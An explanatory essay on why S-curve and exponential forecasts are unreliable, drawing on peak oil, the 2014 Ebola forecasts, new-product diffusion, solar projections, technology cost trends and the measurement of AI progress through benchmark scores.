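In 2020, when many people were fitting S-curves to COVID-19 cases, Constance Crozier ran a simulation to show how unstable the fits are. Crozier picked an S-curve at random, added random errors to points along it, and kept refitting the curve as more points became available. The estimates were very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the middle, nearly straight part of the curve, even with more than 40 points. The fit matched the true curve only when the data had begun to level off. This was easier than real forecasting, because the points really did come from an S-curve.

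Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, ran a similar test with a true ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. Each trial used 16 random points with errors of 0.05. The software could not find a best fit when the points stopped at time −2, where the curve is at 12% of its ceiling, or when they stopped at the inflection point. With points up to time 2, at 88% of the ceiling, it found a fit, but the estimated ceilings across the trials ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to time 3, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

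More data from the early phase do not solve the problem. A reader of Cook's post repeated the test with 10,000 early points and mild assumptions about the parameters. The growth rate was estimated at between 0.91 and 1.01, close to the true value of 1, but the ceiling and the date of the inflection point remained poorly determined.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, by Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis, used some 35,000 simulated fits to produce tables of expected errors. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling should be under 20%, with 90% confidence. Cook's test used larger relative errors in the early data, since an error of 0.05 is over 40% of the true value at time −2, and its reported ranges include the most extreme trials. But real data may not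 be accurate to 10%. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) reports that when he updated a curve of American AIDS victims after ten years, some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis, who had by then fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves, warns that every fitting program has this bias. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, even though he had tried to correct for it. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* found the same bias in the Bass model, a standard model of how new products spread by imitation and individual choice. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted the product. Across twelve innovations, each 10% rise in adoption went with a rise of roughly 5% in the estimated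 ceiling. If that pattern held while adoption doubled, the estimate would rise by about 40%, although the model treats the ceiling as fixed.

Sandberg and colleagues describe how the fitted inflection point stays close to the date of the forecast, even as the forecast is updated. Random errors probably explain much of this. If the latest readings are slightly low by chance, a logistic curve can match them by starting to level off now. If they are slightly high, the best fit is close to a pure exponential and gives no usable estimate of when growth will slow. When growth continues for another year, the new fit puts the slowdown a year later too.

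Choosing a different sigmoid does not easily solve the problem of estimating the ceiling. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, identified 29 models that other researchers had suggested for forecasting technologies, and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. In tests on simulated data, finding a plausible class was easier than finding the best model. Models that fit the same early data about equally well can have very different ceilings, so a good fit is weak evidence for the ceiling a model predicts. This applies equally to the S-shaped curve fitted to METR's time horizons.

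### Peak oil

Oil forecasting is the longest-running public test of these methods. The American geologist M. King Hubbert modeled cumulative oil production as an S-curve. Annual production is the slope of that curve, so it rises, peaks at the inflection point and then declines. Predicting the year of "peak oil" therefore means predicting the inflection point, which in a logistic model comes when half of all recoverable oil has been produced.

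In 1956 Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. He had based the prediction on geologists' estimates of how much oil was recoverable, so the ceiling came from outside the production data. Later he treated the ceiling as a result of his mathematical analysis.

The rest of Hubbert's forecast was much less accurate than its date for the peak. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, American oil output in 2000 was 2.3 times what his symmetrical curve implied. David Deming (2023) recounts that production began to rise again in 2009 and passed the 1970 peak in 2018. Deming argues that predictions from a single curve had little or no validity, and notes that Hubbert himself had conceded that a resource might not follow one.

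Forecasts of peak world oil production failed repeatedly. In 1956 Hubbert expected a peak of about 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000, but production passed that level in 1967. A later forecast put the peak at about 40 billion barrels a year in about 1995, according to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*. The geologist Colin Campbell predicted a world peak in 1989, then in 2004, then in 2010. In 2001 the geologist Kenneth Deffeyes used the growth of production and reserves to calculate that the world would produce 2.12 trillion barrels in total, and wrote, "No educated guesses go in." He expected the peak around 2005 and eventually named the date as 24 November 2005.

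World oil supply fell by around 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026 because a war disrupted shipping from the Gulf. Anadolu Agency's *Global oil production recovers as Hormuz shipments resume, IEA says* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expected supply to recover to 110.1 million barrels a day in 2027. That is about 40 billion barrels a year, the level Hubbert had forecast for 1995, though the two totals may not count exactly the same liquids.

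These forecasts failed partly because new drilling methods raised the ceiling by making it possible to extract oil that Hubbert's estimates had left out. A fit restricted to the old methods looks much better. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fitted a logistic curve to American crude produced by traditional extraction alone. With 85% of the curve already observed, the fit gives the ceiling to within 2.8% and puts the midpoint, when production should peak, at June 1976, give or take three months. Those margins assume that the logistic curve is correct, and production actually peaked in 1970, well outside the margin for the midpoint.

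Modis would defend the method by saying that an S-curve describes growth under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that already occurred during the period covered by the data. If competitors launched powerful new products throughout that period, another such launch does not invalidate the forecast. This condition is reasonable but hard to apply in advance. Oil companies had been improving their drilling methods for decades, and few forecasters could have known which improvement would open up a new resource.

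### What forecasters can do instead

The best remedy is to use a ceiling known independently of the data. When a new variant of a virus replaces an old one, its share of cases cannot exceed 100%. The mathematics magazine Plus describes this approach for the Omicron variant of COVID-19. If *y* is Omicron's share and the ceiling *L* is 1, the quantity $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$ rises in a straight line, whose slope is the difference between the growth rates of Omicron and the older Delta variant. Researchers extended that line when Omicron made up less than 2% of cases, and the predicted timing agreed with later survey data. The forecast was early, because at 2% the ratio $\frac{y}{1-y}$ still has to double between five and six times before the variant makes up half of all cases.

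Such ceilings are rare, and growth can stop below an upper limit. An epidemic, for example, may end long before it infects everyone. Even with a correct ceiling, the timing remains uncertain because it depends on the form of the damping. For a known ceiling, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* suggests drawing the pure exponential first and then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it.

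Forecasters who do not know the ceiling can estimate it from similar cases. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* recommends using the parameters of a comparable earlier product, which gives a forecast before the new one goes on sale. A more careful method uses a range of past cases to assign a prior probability to each possible ceiling, then updates those probabilities as new data arrive. This prevents absurd estimates and gives a range that reflects the uncertainty. But early data can barely change the probabilities for the ceiling, so the forecast will mostly depend on the choice of past cases, and forecasters often leave out the failures.

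Forecasters can sometimes measure the damping directly. *Think before you fit* lists measuring different outputs as one way to improve identifiability. In an epidemic, for example, blood tests can show how many people are already immune, while case counts show only how fast the disease is spreading. A company could ask people who have not bought its new product whether they ever would. Such measurements help only if the forecaster knows what will eventually limit growth.

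Shortening the forecast avoids much of the problem. In the two-ceilings example, a forecaster at period three could ignore the ceiling and still be fairly accurate for a while. The two curves with the same *k* are 13% apart after one more period and 27% apart after two. After four, one is twice as high as the other, and after seven it is more than five times as high. The safe range depends on the number of doublings ahead, not the number of years, so it is short for anything that grows quickly. Such a short forecast is also little help with long-term planning, such as for a power station.

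For longer ranges, a forecaster can report a family of curves with different ceilings and shapes, all consistent with the data. Hubbert recommended this in 1956. Meade and Islam found that combining the forecasts of several models tended to work better than relying on any one of them. But a family of only logistic curves will share their bias towards low ceilings, and adding parameters does not fix this. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examined six innovations and found that the estimates from more flexible models shifted even more as new data arrived. The family should therefore include at least one curve whose ceiling is too far away to matter over the forecast period.

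## How early forecasts of epidemics and new technologies turned out

Epidemiologists and technology analysts have used growth rates and S-shaped curves for decades to make forecasts, and the outcomes of many of those forecasts are now known. The best-documented epidemic is the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Many teams published forecasts while cases were still rising. The evidence on technologies comes from product sales, solar power and long records of falling costs.

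### From a growth rate to a reproduction number

Epidemiologists can convert an epidemic's growth rate into its basic reproduction number, $R_0$, if they know the generation interval *G*, the time between one infection and the infections it causes. Suppose each infected person infects $R_0$ others exactly *G* days later. New cases then multiply by $R_0$ every *G* days. Exponential growth at rate *r* multiplies them by $e^{rG}$ over the same time, so

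$$R_0 = e^{rG} = 2^{G/T},$$

where *T* is the doubling time.

*Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) used this formula for Ebola with a generation interval of 15 days. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), put the doubling time of reported cases in summer 2014 at 15 to 20 days in Liberia and 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. With those doubling times, the formula gives an $R_0$ of 1.7 to 2.0 for Liberia and 1.3 to 1.4 for Sierra Leone.

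The result also depends on how much the generation interval varies. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2007) shows that if people become infectious as soon as they are infected and recover at a constant rate, the formula becomes $R_0 = 1 + rG$. A 15-day doubling time then gives about 1.7 instead of 2.0, so two teams that agree on an epidemic's growth rate can still publish different reproduction numbers.

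An epidemic shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case initially infects $R_0$ people, transmission must fall by more than a fraction $1 - 1/R_0$ for this to happen. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* cites estimates of $R_0$ from 1.2 to 2.2 for the West African epidemic. Those estimates imply a required fall of between 17% and 55%, so fairly moderate changes in behaviour could have been enough to turn rapid growth into decline.

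### Outbreaks that grow more slowly than exponentially

Many outbreaks never grow exponentially, even at the start. The generalized-growth model allows for this with one extra parameter:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C^{p}.$$

*C* is the cumulative number of cases and *p*, which lies between 0 and 1, is called the "deceleration of growth" parameter. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is 0, the number of new cases per day is constant. For values in between, dividing both sides by $C^p$ and integrating gives the solution in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*:

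$$C(t) = \left[r(1-p)\,t + C(0)^{1-p}\right]^{1/(1-p)}.$$

With *p* = 0.5, for example, cases grow roughly with the square of time. The proportional growth rate is $rC^{p-1}$, which equals *r* only when *p* is 1 and otherwise falls as cases accumulate. The doubling time therefore lengthens even while there are still plenty of people left to infect.

The table shows three outbreaks that start with 10 cases and the same initial growth rate, equivalent to doubling every two weeks.

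| Week | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 34 | 29 |
| 10 | 320 | 139 | 75 |
| 20 | 10,240 | 774 | 199 |

After four weeks, the first two differ by 15%, which ordinary reporting errors could hide. After twenty weeks they differ thirteenfold.

Epidemics often grow more slowly than exponentially when a disease spreads through close contact, because infected people keep meeting the same few relatives and neighbours, many of whom have already caught it. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues report in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* that more than 70% of Ebola transmission could be traced to family or extended family. People also became more careful as they heard about cases nearby. For the 2022 mpox outbreaks in seven European countries, *Data-driven estimation of the instantaneous reproduction number and growth rates* found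 that most estimates of *p* were below 0.5, and linked this to clustered contacts. Influenza, which spreads through the air, comes closer to exponential growth, especially in a pandemic.

National totals can hide the slowdown in local outbreaks. In West Africa, local outbreaks started at different times and each slowed after a few generations of infection, but their sum looked exponential because the disease kept spreading to new districts. Chowell and colleagues think that five to ten weeks of district data are enough to recognise this pattern, but the World Health Organization released its district data only in November 2014, after the main surge. Even knowing *p* would not have let forecasters predict the epidemic's final size, because a generalized-growth curve with *p* above 0 never stops rising.

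### The Ebola forecasts of 2014

CDC's Ebola report, published on 26 September 2014, used case counts up to late August. CDC estimated that if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. It thought the real number of cases was about 2.5 times the reported number, which brought the total to 1.4 million. It got the factor of 2.5 by comparing the number of hospital beds its model implied with experts' estimates of the beds in use.

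CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016) gives a final count of 28,616 cases. The forecast of 1.4 million was about 49 times that, but it included unreported cases and left out Guinea, while the final count includes Guinea and runs to April 2016. *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015) gives 22,092 reported cases in all three countries by 25 January 2015. Guinea had already reported 2,695 by late December, which leaves at most about 19,400 for the other two. The forecast for reported cases in those two countries was about 28 times too high.

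The comparison in CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) shows that almost all of that error came from Liberia. The table adds earlier dates and a forecast by Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, who fitted a logistic curve to Liberia's cases.

| Forecast of cumulative reported cases | For | Forecast | Reported | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, Liberia | 9 September 2014 | 2,618 | 2,407 | 1.09 |
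| CDC, Sierra Leone | 13 September 2014 | 1,505 | 1,620 | 0.93 |
| CDC, Liberia | 31 October 2014 | 23,000 | 6,525 | 3.5 |
| CDC, Liberia | 27 December 2014 | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |
| CDC, Sierra Leone | 27 December 2014 | 7,600 | 9,409 | 0.81 |
| Logistic curve, Liberia | end of epidemic | 5,000 | 10,678 | 0.47 |

The CDC model's forecasts for about two weeks ahead were within 9% of reported cases in both countries. Its forecasts for four months ahead were far too high for Liberia and somewhat too low for Sierra Leone. Uncertainty about the doubling time cannot explain the Liberian error. Starting from 2,618 cases on 9 September, doubling every 15 days gives about 400,000 by 27 December, and doubling every 20 days gives about 114,000. Even the lower figure is 14 times the number reported, so the growth rate must have fallen a great deal.

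The logistic curve erred in the other direction, forecasting too low a total. It correctly showed that Liberia's exponential phase was over, while a rival model had projected that 27% of the population of Monrovia, the capital, would be infected if nothing more was done. But the curve's 95% confidence interval for the final total was 4,574 to 5,445, and Liberia had already reported more than that by the end of October, three weeks before the paper came out.

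### How much of the gap came from the response

The CDC had described its figure as what would happen without further action or changes in behaviour, but both followed. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) estimated that treatment units alone prevented 2,244 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues) put the number at 9,097 with community care and safe burials included. The gap between forecast and reported cases on 31 October was about 16,500, so these measures would explain roughly 55% of it.

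That 55% comes from the same model that produced the forecast, so it is not an independent estimate. If the model overestimated how fast Ebola would have spread without treatment units, it also overestimated how many cases the units prevented.

The timing suggests that foreign aid did not start the decline in Ebola cases. Weekly cases in Liberia peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before CDC published its forecast. *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic* notes that most treatment units were built after cases began to fall. By then, Liberians had been acting for weeks. In Monrovia, before the documented fall in cases, health workers isolated many patients and burial teams quickly removed bodies. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* credits no single factor and lists the government's leadership and communities' efforts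 alongside international assistance.

Part of the error probably arose because the model treated each country as one population in which anyone could infect anyone else. In the Guinean district of Guéckédou, where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. Local behaviour may have contributed to the slower growth, so the district's data cannot show exactly how much of the error came from the model's structure.

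In CDC's scenario with intervention, the share of patients in treatment units rises from 10% to 13% in the month after 23 September and reaches 70% only in late December. Daily cases peak at 1,335. In reality, the worst weeks in Liberia and Sierra Leone, added together, averaged fewer than 200 cases a day. But isolation also improved much faster than the scenario assumed. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues estimated that by October about 20% of Liberia's patients were in treatment units and another 35% were in community care or similar settings.

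Changed behaviour and the response probably explain a large part of the gap, perhaps most of it, and the assumption of uniform mixing probably explains some of the rest. The evidence doesn't support a precise split, because nobody can observe what would have happened in Liberia if people had kept behaving as they did in August.

Other teams made the same kind of error. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling papers. Of 22 forecasts that assumed no additional response, 18 were too high. Each extra week in the forecast period raised the average percentage error by 29%, which compounds to nearly thirteenfold over ten weeks. Models that limited growth in some way had 90% lower errors, but having more parameters made no clear difference. Such a limit can improve a forecast without explaining why growth slowed, since it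 can reproduce the effect of either changed behaviour or clustered contacts.

The review also found that estimates of $R_0$ based on cumulative counts had confidence intervals about 85% narrower than those based on separate weekly counts. Each cumulative total includes the counts from all earlier weeks, so the errors in the totals are correlated, and a model that treats them as independent will produce estimates that seem more precise than they are.

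### Why the peak matters so much

Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, checked the weekly forecasts they had made for part of Sierra Leone during the Ebola epidemic. The forecasts were well calibrated one or two weeks ahead, or about one generation of infections, meaning that outcomes fell inside the stated ranges about as often as they should. Calibration got steadily worse beyond that.

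At Delft University of Technology, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, worked out why longer forecasts fail. They concluded that accurate long-term forecasts are possible only after the peak of new infections, which is the inflection point of the cumulative curve. Their argument uses a formula for the logistic curve through three equally spaced measurements, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. Its ceiling is

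$$L = y_1 + \frac{(y_2 - y_1)^2}{y_2}\cdot\frac{1}{\dfrac{y_2}{y_3} - \dfrac{y_1}{y_2}}.$$

When growth is exponential, $y_2/y_3$ equals $y_1/y_2$, so the last denominator in the formula for the ceiling is zero. Early in an epidemic, growth is nearly exponential and that denominator is nearly zero, so a tiny error in one measurement changes the estimated ceiling enormously.

In one of their examples, the curve has a growth rate of 0.5 a day and its inflection point on day 15. If a forecaster has exact counts for days 0 and 2.5 but a count for day 5 that is 1% too low, the formula gives a ceiling only a quarter of the true one. If the day 5 count is 1% too high, no logistic curve passes through the three points. If the forecaster waits until day 15 and uses days 0, 7.5 and 15, a 1% error in the last count changes the estimated ceiling by only about 2%.

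Prasse and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the first third of the first COVID-19 wave in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and South Africa. The curves matched the past well but gave useful forecasts for only about four days. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest that nobody can accurately predict the later course of an outbreak while cumulative infections still follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Forecasters can apply this rule during an outbreak because it uses only past data.

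Their analysis assumes that the rates of infection and recovery stay constant, which makes forecasting easier than it is in real life. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, found that the end of an epidemic cannot be calculated with certainty even after the peak. This was also true with error-free simulated data.

### Building the bend into the forecast

If most forecasts overshoot near a peak, one remedy is to reduce them in advance. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, call their version "epimodulation". It takes the forecast from any existing model, $\hat{y}$, and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the forecast cases add up:

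$$\tilde{y}_{t+k} = \hat{y}_{t+k}\,\exp\left(-\theta\sum_{i=t}^{t+k}\hat{y}_i\right).$$

In a standard epidemic model, an exponential of this form gives the fraction of people still susceptible to infection. A larger θ makes the forecast growth slow sooner. The method sets θ to the value that would have given the best forecasts from earlier dates in the data.

Epimodulation cut the average error of three simple statistical models of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States by 10.2% overall and by 20.7% during the first Omicron wave. For influenza, it cut the error by 19.5% overall and by about 25% in the main season. It also improved the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast from many teams, which was already hard to beat, by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks. A press release carried by PreventionWeb put the improvement at up to 55% during peaks, more than twice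 the largest average improvement in the preprint.

These gains were largest for forecasts four weeks ahead, which a hospital can use to plan its beds. One week ahead, the method cut errors by 8% to 16% for influenza but made little difference for COVID-19. It does not improve forecasts of a new disease's first wave while growth is still accelerating. In the researchers' simulation, θ stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, because nothing in the earlier data suggested that growth would slow.

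### New products and the Bass model

Sales of a new product raise a similar problem. The Bass model, in which people buy independently or by imitation, comes from *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by the marketing scholar Frank Bass. If *N* people out of an eventual *L* have bought it, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \left(a + b\,\frac{N}{L}\right)(L - N).$$

The last bracket is the number of people who have yet to buy. Each of them has a constant yearly chance of buying, the innovation coefficient *a*, plus a chance that rises with the share of people who already own the product. The imitation coefficient *b* sets how strongly that second chance rises. (Most textbooks write *p* and *q* for *a* and *b*.) When *a* is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic curve.

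Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, found that *a* averaged about 0.03 and *b* about 0.38. With these values, annual sales peak after $\ln(b/a)/(a+b) \approx 6.2$ years, when 46% of eventual buyers have the product.

Multiplying out the equation shows why early sales are such a poor guide:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aL + (b-a)N - \frac{b}{L}N^2.$$

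A product with half the innovation coefficient and twice the ceiling of another has the same first term. Forecasters can tell the two apart only by the last term, which slows sales down. With the average coefficients, that term equals 2% of annual sales when 5% of eventual buyers have bought, 18% when 20% have, and almost three-quarters when sales peak. Before the peak, ordinary variation in sales can easily hide it.

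Bass himself accepted how much this limits the model. In *New Product Diffusion Models in Marketing* (1990), he, Vijay Mahajan and Eitan Muller reviewed two decades of work and concluded that by the time there are enough observations for reliable estimates, it is too late to use the estimates for forecasting.

### Two decades of low forecasts for solar power

The International Energy Agency publishes energy projections each year in its *World Energy Outlook*. The 2009 edition, published when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030 in its main scenario. The world passed that level in 2016, and by the end of 2023 it had about 1,419 gigawatts, nearly six times the projection. The 2010 edition projected 180 gigawatts for 2024, but the world reached that level around January 2015, according to the Energy Watch Group, a research network.

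The 2009 projection implied that capacity would double about every six years. It actually doubled about every two years and four months until 2023. The agency repeatedly raised its projections, but for much of this period it still projected that annual additions would stay roughly flat. This meant assuming that exponential growth would immediately become linear, and the agency repeatedly made that assumption just before another record year.

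The IEA can reply that its scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not predictions. That is a fair defence of any single edition, and of CDC's Ebola figure. It is less convincing for a long run of errors in the same direction, because the IEA could have learned from experience that governments kept adding support and manufacturers kept cutting costs.

Other modellers also underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from large models of energy and the economy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection was above 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

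Solar power is a famous example partly because it did so well, and a fair test of extrapolation has to include many technologies. In the early 1970s, for example, forecasters who extended the growth of nuclear power expected far more of it by 2000 than the world built.

### Farmer and Lafond's test of extrapolation

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested cost forecasts against historical costs for 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. For each forecast, they estimated the trend from the last *m* yearly changes and extended it τ years ahead.

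Two errors then add up. The future shocks accumulate, and if they are independent with standard deviation σ, they contribute a variance of $\sigma^2\tau$. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, because past shocks affected it. Its variance is $\sigma^2/m$, and extending it over τ years multiplies the mistake by τ, and hence the variance by $\tau^2$. The typical size of the total error, in logarithms, is therefore

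$$\sigma\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

When a forecast covers fewer years than the data series, most of its error comes from shocks. Over longer periods, error in the estimated trend matters more, and the total error grows almost in proportion to the number of years ahead. The table shows the typical error for a technology whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, or about 15%. A factor of 2 means that the actual cost will typically lie between half and twice the forecast.

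| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 10 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

If a technology's cost has fallen by about 10% a year for ten years, the central forecast for twenty years from now is 12% of today's cost, with a typical range of 4% to 39%. That range is wide but still informative for someone deciding whether to plan for much cheaper technology.

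Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from many past dates, using only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. They compared each forecast with what happened and divided the error by the size the theory predicted. The scaled errors from very different technologies fell close to a single distribution, so a forecaster can use the combined record of all these technologies to set error bands for one with a short history.

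They corrected the simple formula above, which gives bands that are too narrow because shocks in successive years tend to go in the same direction. With the amount of correlation they settled on, long-range bands widen by about a third. The bands also need fatter tails when σ is estimated from only a few years of data.

The test has limits as a guide to anything new. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had shown clear improvement, so the results are little help in recognising one that will stall. They forecast costs, which can keep falling by a constant percentage for decades, rather than sales, which eventually stop growing as buyers run out. Their method does well partly because it doesn't estimate a ceiling or the date of a slowdown, the two quantities that the Ebola and Bass forecasts got wrong.

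Forecasters can extrapolate much further ahead in some fields than in others. Ebola forecasts became unreliable after a couple of weeks and COVID-19 curves after a few days, while cost trends often remained informative for a decade or more. An epidemic can double several times while a technology's cost falls by a few per cent, and people can change their behaviour in days. Forecasters therefore need to retest a range that works in one field before relying on it in another, preferably by making forecasts from past dates, as Farmer and Lafond did.

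### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on forecasts, and their actions can prevent the outcome that was forecast. Chowell and colleagues think the dire early estimates probably helped bring about the strong international response to Ebola. By March 2015, ten countries had provided about $2.2 billion in aid. Funk and colleagues call the 1.4 million figure a gross overestimate but note that others later described it as a "call to arms".

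A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Semiconductor companies used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to set targets for their research and equipment. This probably helped keep the trend going. The law's long success is therefore weaker evidence for extrapolating trends in industries that don't work to a shared schedule.

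Self-defeating forecasts are hard to score. If a forecast of rising AI fraud led banks to tighten their checks and fraud then stayed flat, the forecaster could claim success and critics could claim a false alarm. The Ebola case shows that both could be partly right. Forecasters can reduce the ambiguity by publishing scenarios with and without a response, as CDC did, and recording how quickly the response arrives. They can also predict the next few weeks, before any response has had time to work. CDC's two-week forecasts were within 9%, which showed that its estimate of the current growth rate was sound, but not how long that growth would last.

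## Turning AI test results into a trend

AI capability has no natural unit like disease cases or gigawatts, so researchers have to construct one from test results before they can estimate a growth rate. The usual measure, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, obscures progress when scores are near 0% or 100%. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index were built to reduce this problem, but both require tests that the best models still partly fail.

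### Why percentage scores trace an S

Suppose a model correctly answers every question easier than its level of ability and fails the rest. Its score is then the share of questions below that level. Most tests have a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between. If the model's ability rises steadily, its score therefore rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle questions, and slowly again near the end.

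The logistic function, $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, gives a simple version of this. The table shows the score $s(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$ when ability rises by one unit a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | – |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| 4 | −2 | 11.9% | 10.1 points |
| 6 | 0 | 50.0% | 38.1 points |
| 8 | 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 points |
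| 10 | 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 points |
| 12 | 6 | 99.8% | 1.6 points |

A test score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so it would flatten at both ends even if ability rose faster every year. An S-shaped curve is therefore no evidence that ability improved more slowly. It doesn't rule out a slowdown either, since the curve would look much the same if a model had stopped improving at 98%.

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that scores stay near zero even as models improve, which makes progress appear to lag. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a 0.5% chance of answering each one correctly gets none right about 61% of the time. A model with four times that chance still gets none right about 13% of the time. Humanity's Last Exam started with such a floor because of how its makers chose the questions.

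MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, had the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Random guessing gives 25%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is around 93%. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4 by less than four points. But if the ceiling is 93.5%, GPT-4 fell 7.1 points short of it and GPT-4.1 only 3.3, so the newer model made fewer than half as many avoidable mistakes. Lee notes, however, that differences this small could be noise.

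### A network test that went from never to always

A single long task scored as pass or fail is an extreme case, because the success rate can jump from 0% to 100% between one model and the next. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures whether models can compromise simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the institute's hardest network, which was well secured and had no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that both newer models succeeded, without human help, in every run they completed.

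The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra starting access. The result is strong evidence of a large gain in capability, but a company with active defenders would be a harder target.

The size of the gain is difficult to work out when the results are only "never" and "always". At 95% confidence, a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, and one that succeeds ten times out of ten could have a rate as low as 74%. Going from 26% to 74% is a gain of only about two units on the scale in the table, while going from 0.2% to 99.8% is a gain of twelve. When every attempt fails, testers can't tell a model that nearly got in from one that made no progress unless they also record how far each attempt went.

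Results on easier tests gave some warning. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. Once models always succeed on a test, testers can still compare them by cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the hardest network was $168.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden jumps for years before that. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, but versions with about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more did far better. Researchers in this dispute plotted scores against the size of the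 model or the computing power used to train it, rather than against time.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that the choice of score created most of these jumps. Many tests counted an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. As with the 100-step software project, steady gains on each part then look like a jump in the whole. If errors are independent, raising the accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the score on five-digit answers from 3% to 17% to 59%. When the researchers gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures, neither of which gave partial credit.

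Later work supported much, but not all, of this. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let models keep trying each problem until they succeeded, which made tiny success rates measurable. The researchers could then use small models to predict a larger one's coding performance very closely. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that, even with smoother scoring, models stayed at chance on some tests until their prediction error on training text fell below a threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump in performance appear earlier. In some cases, this let the researchers predict the jump for models trained with up to four times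 as much computing power.

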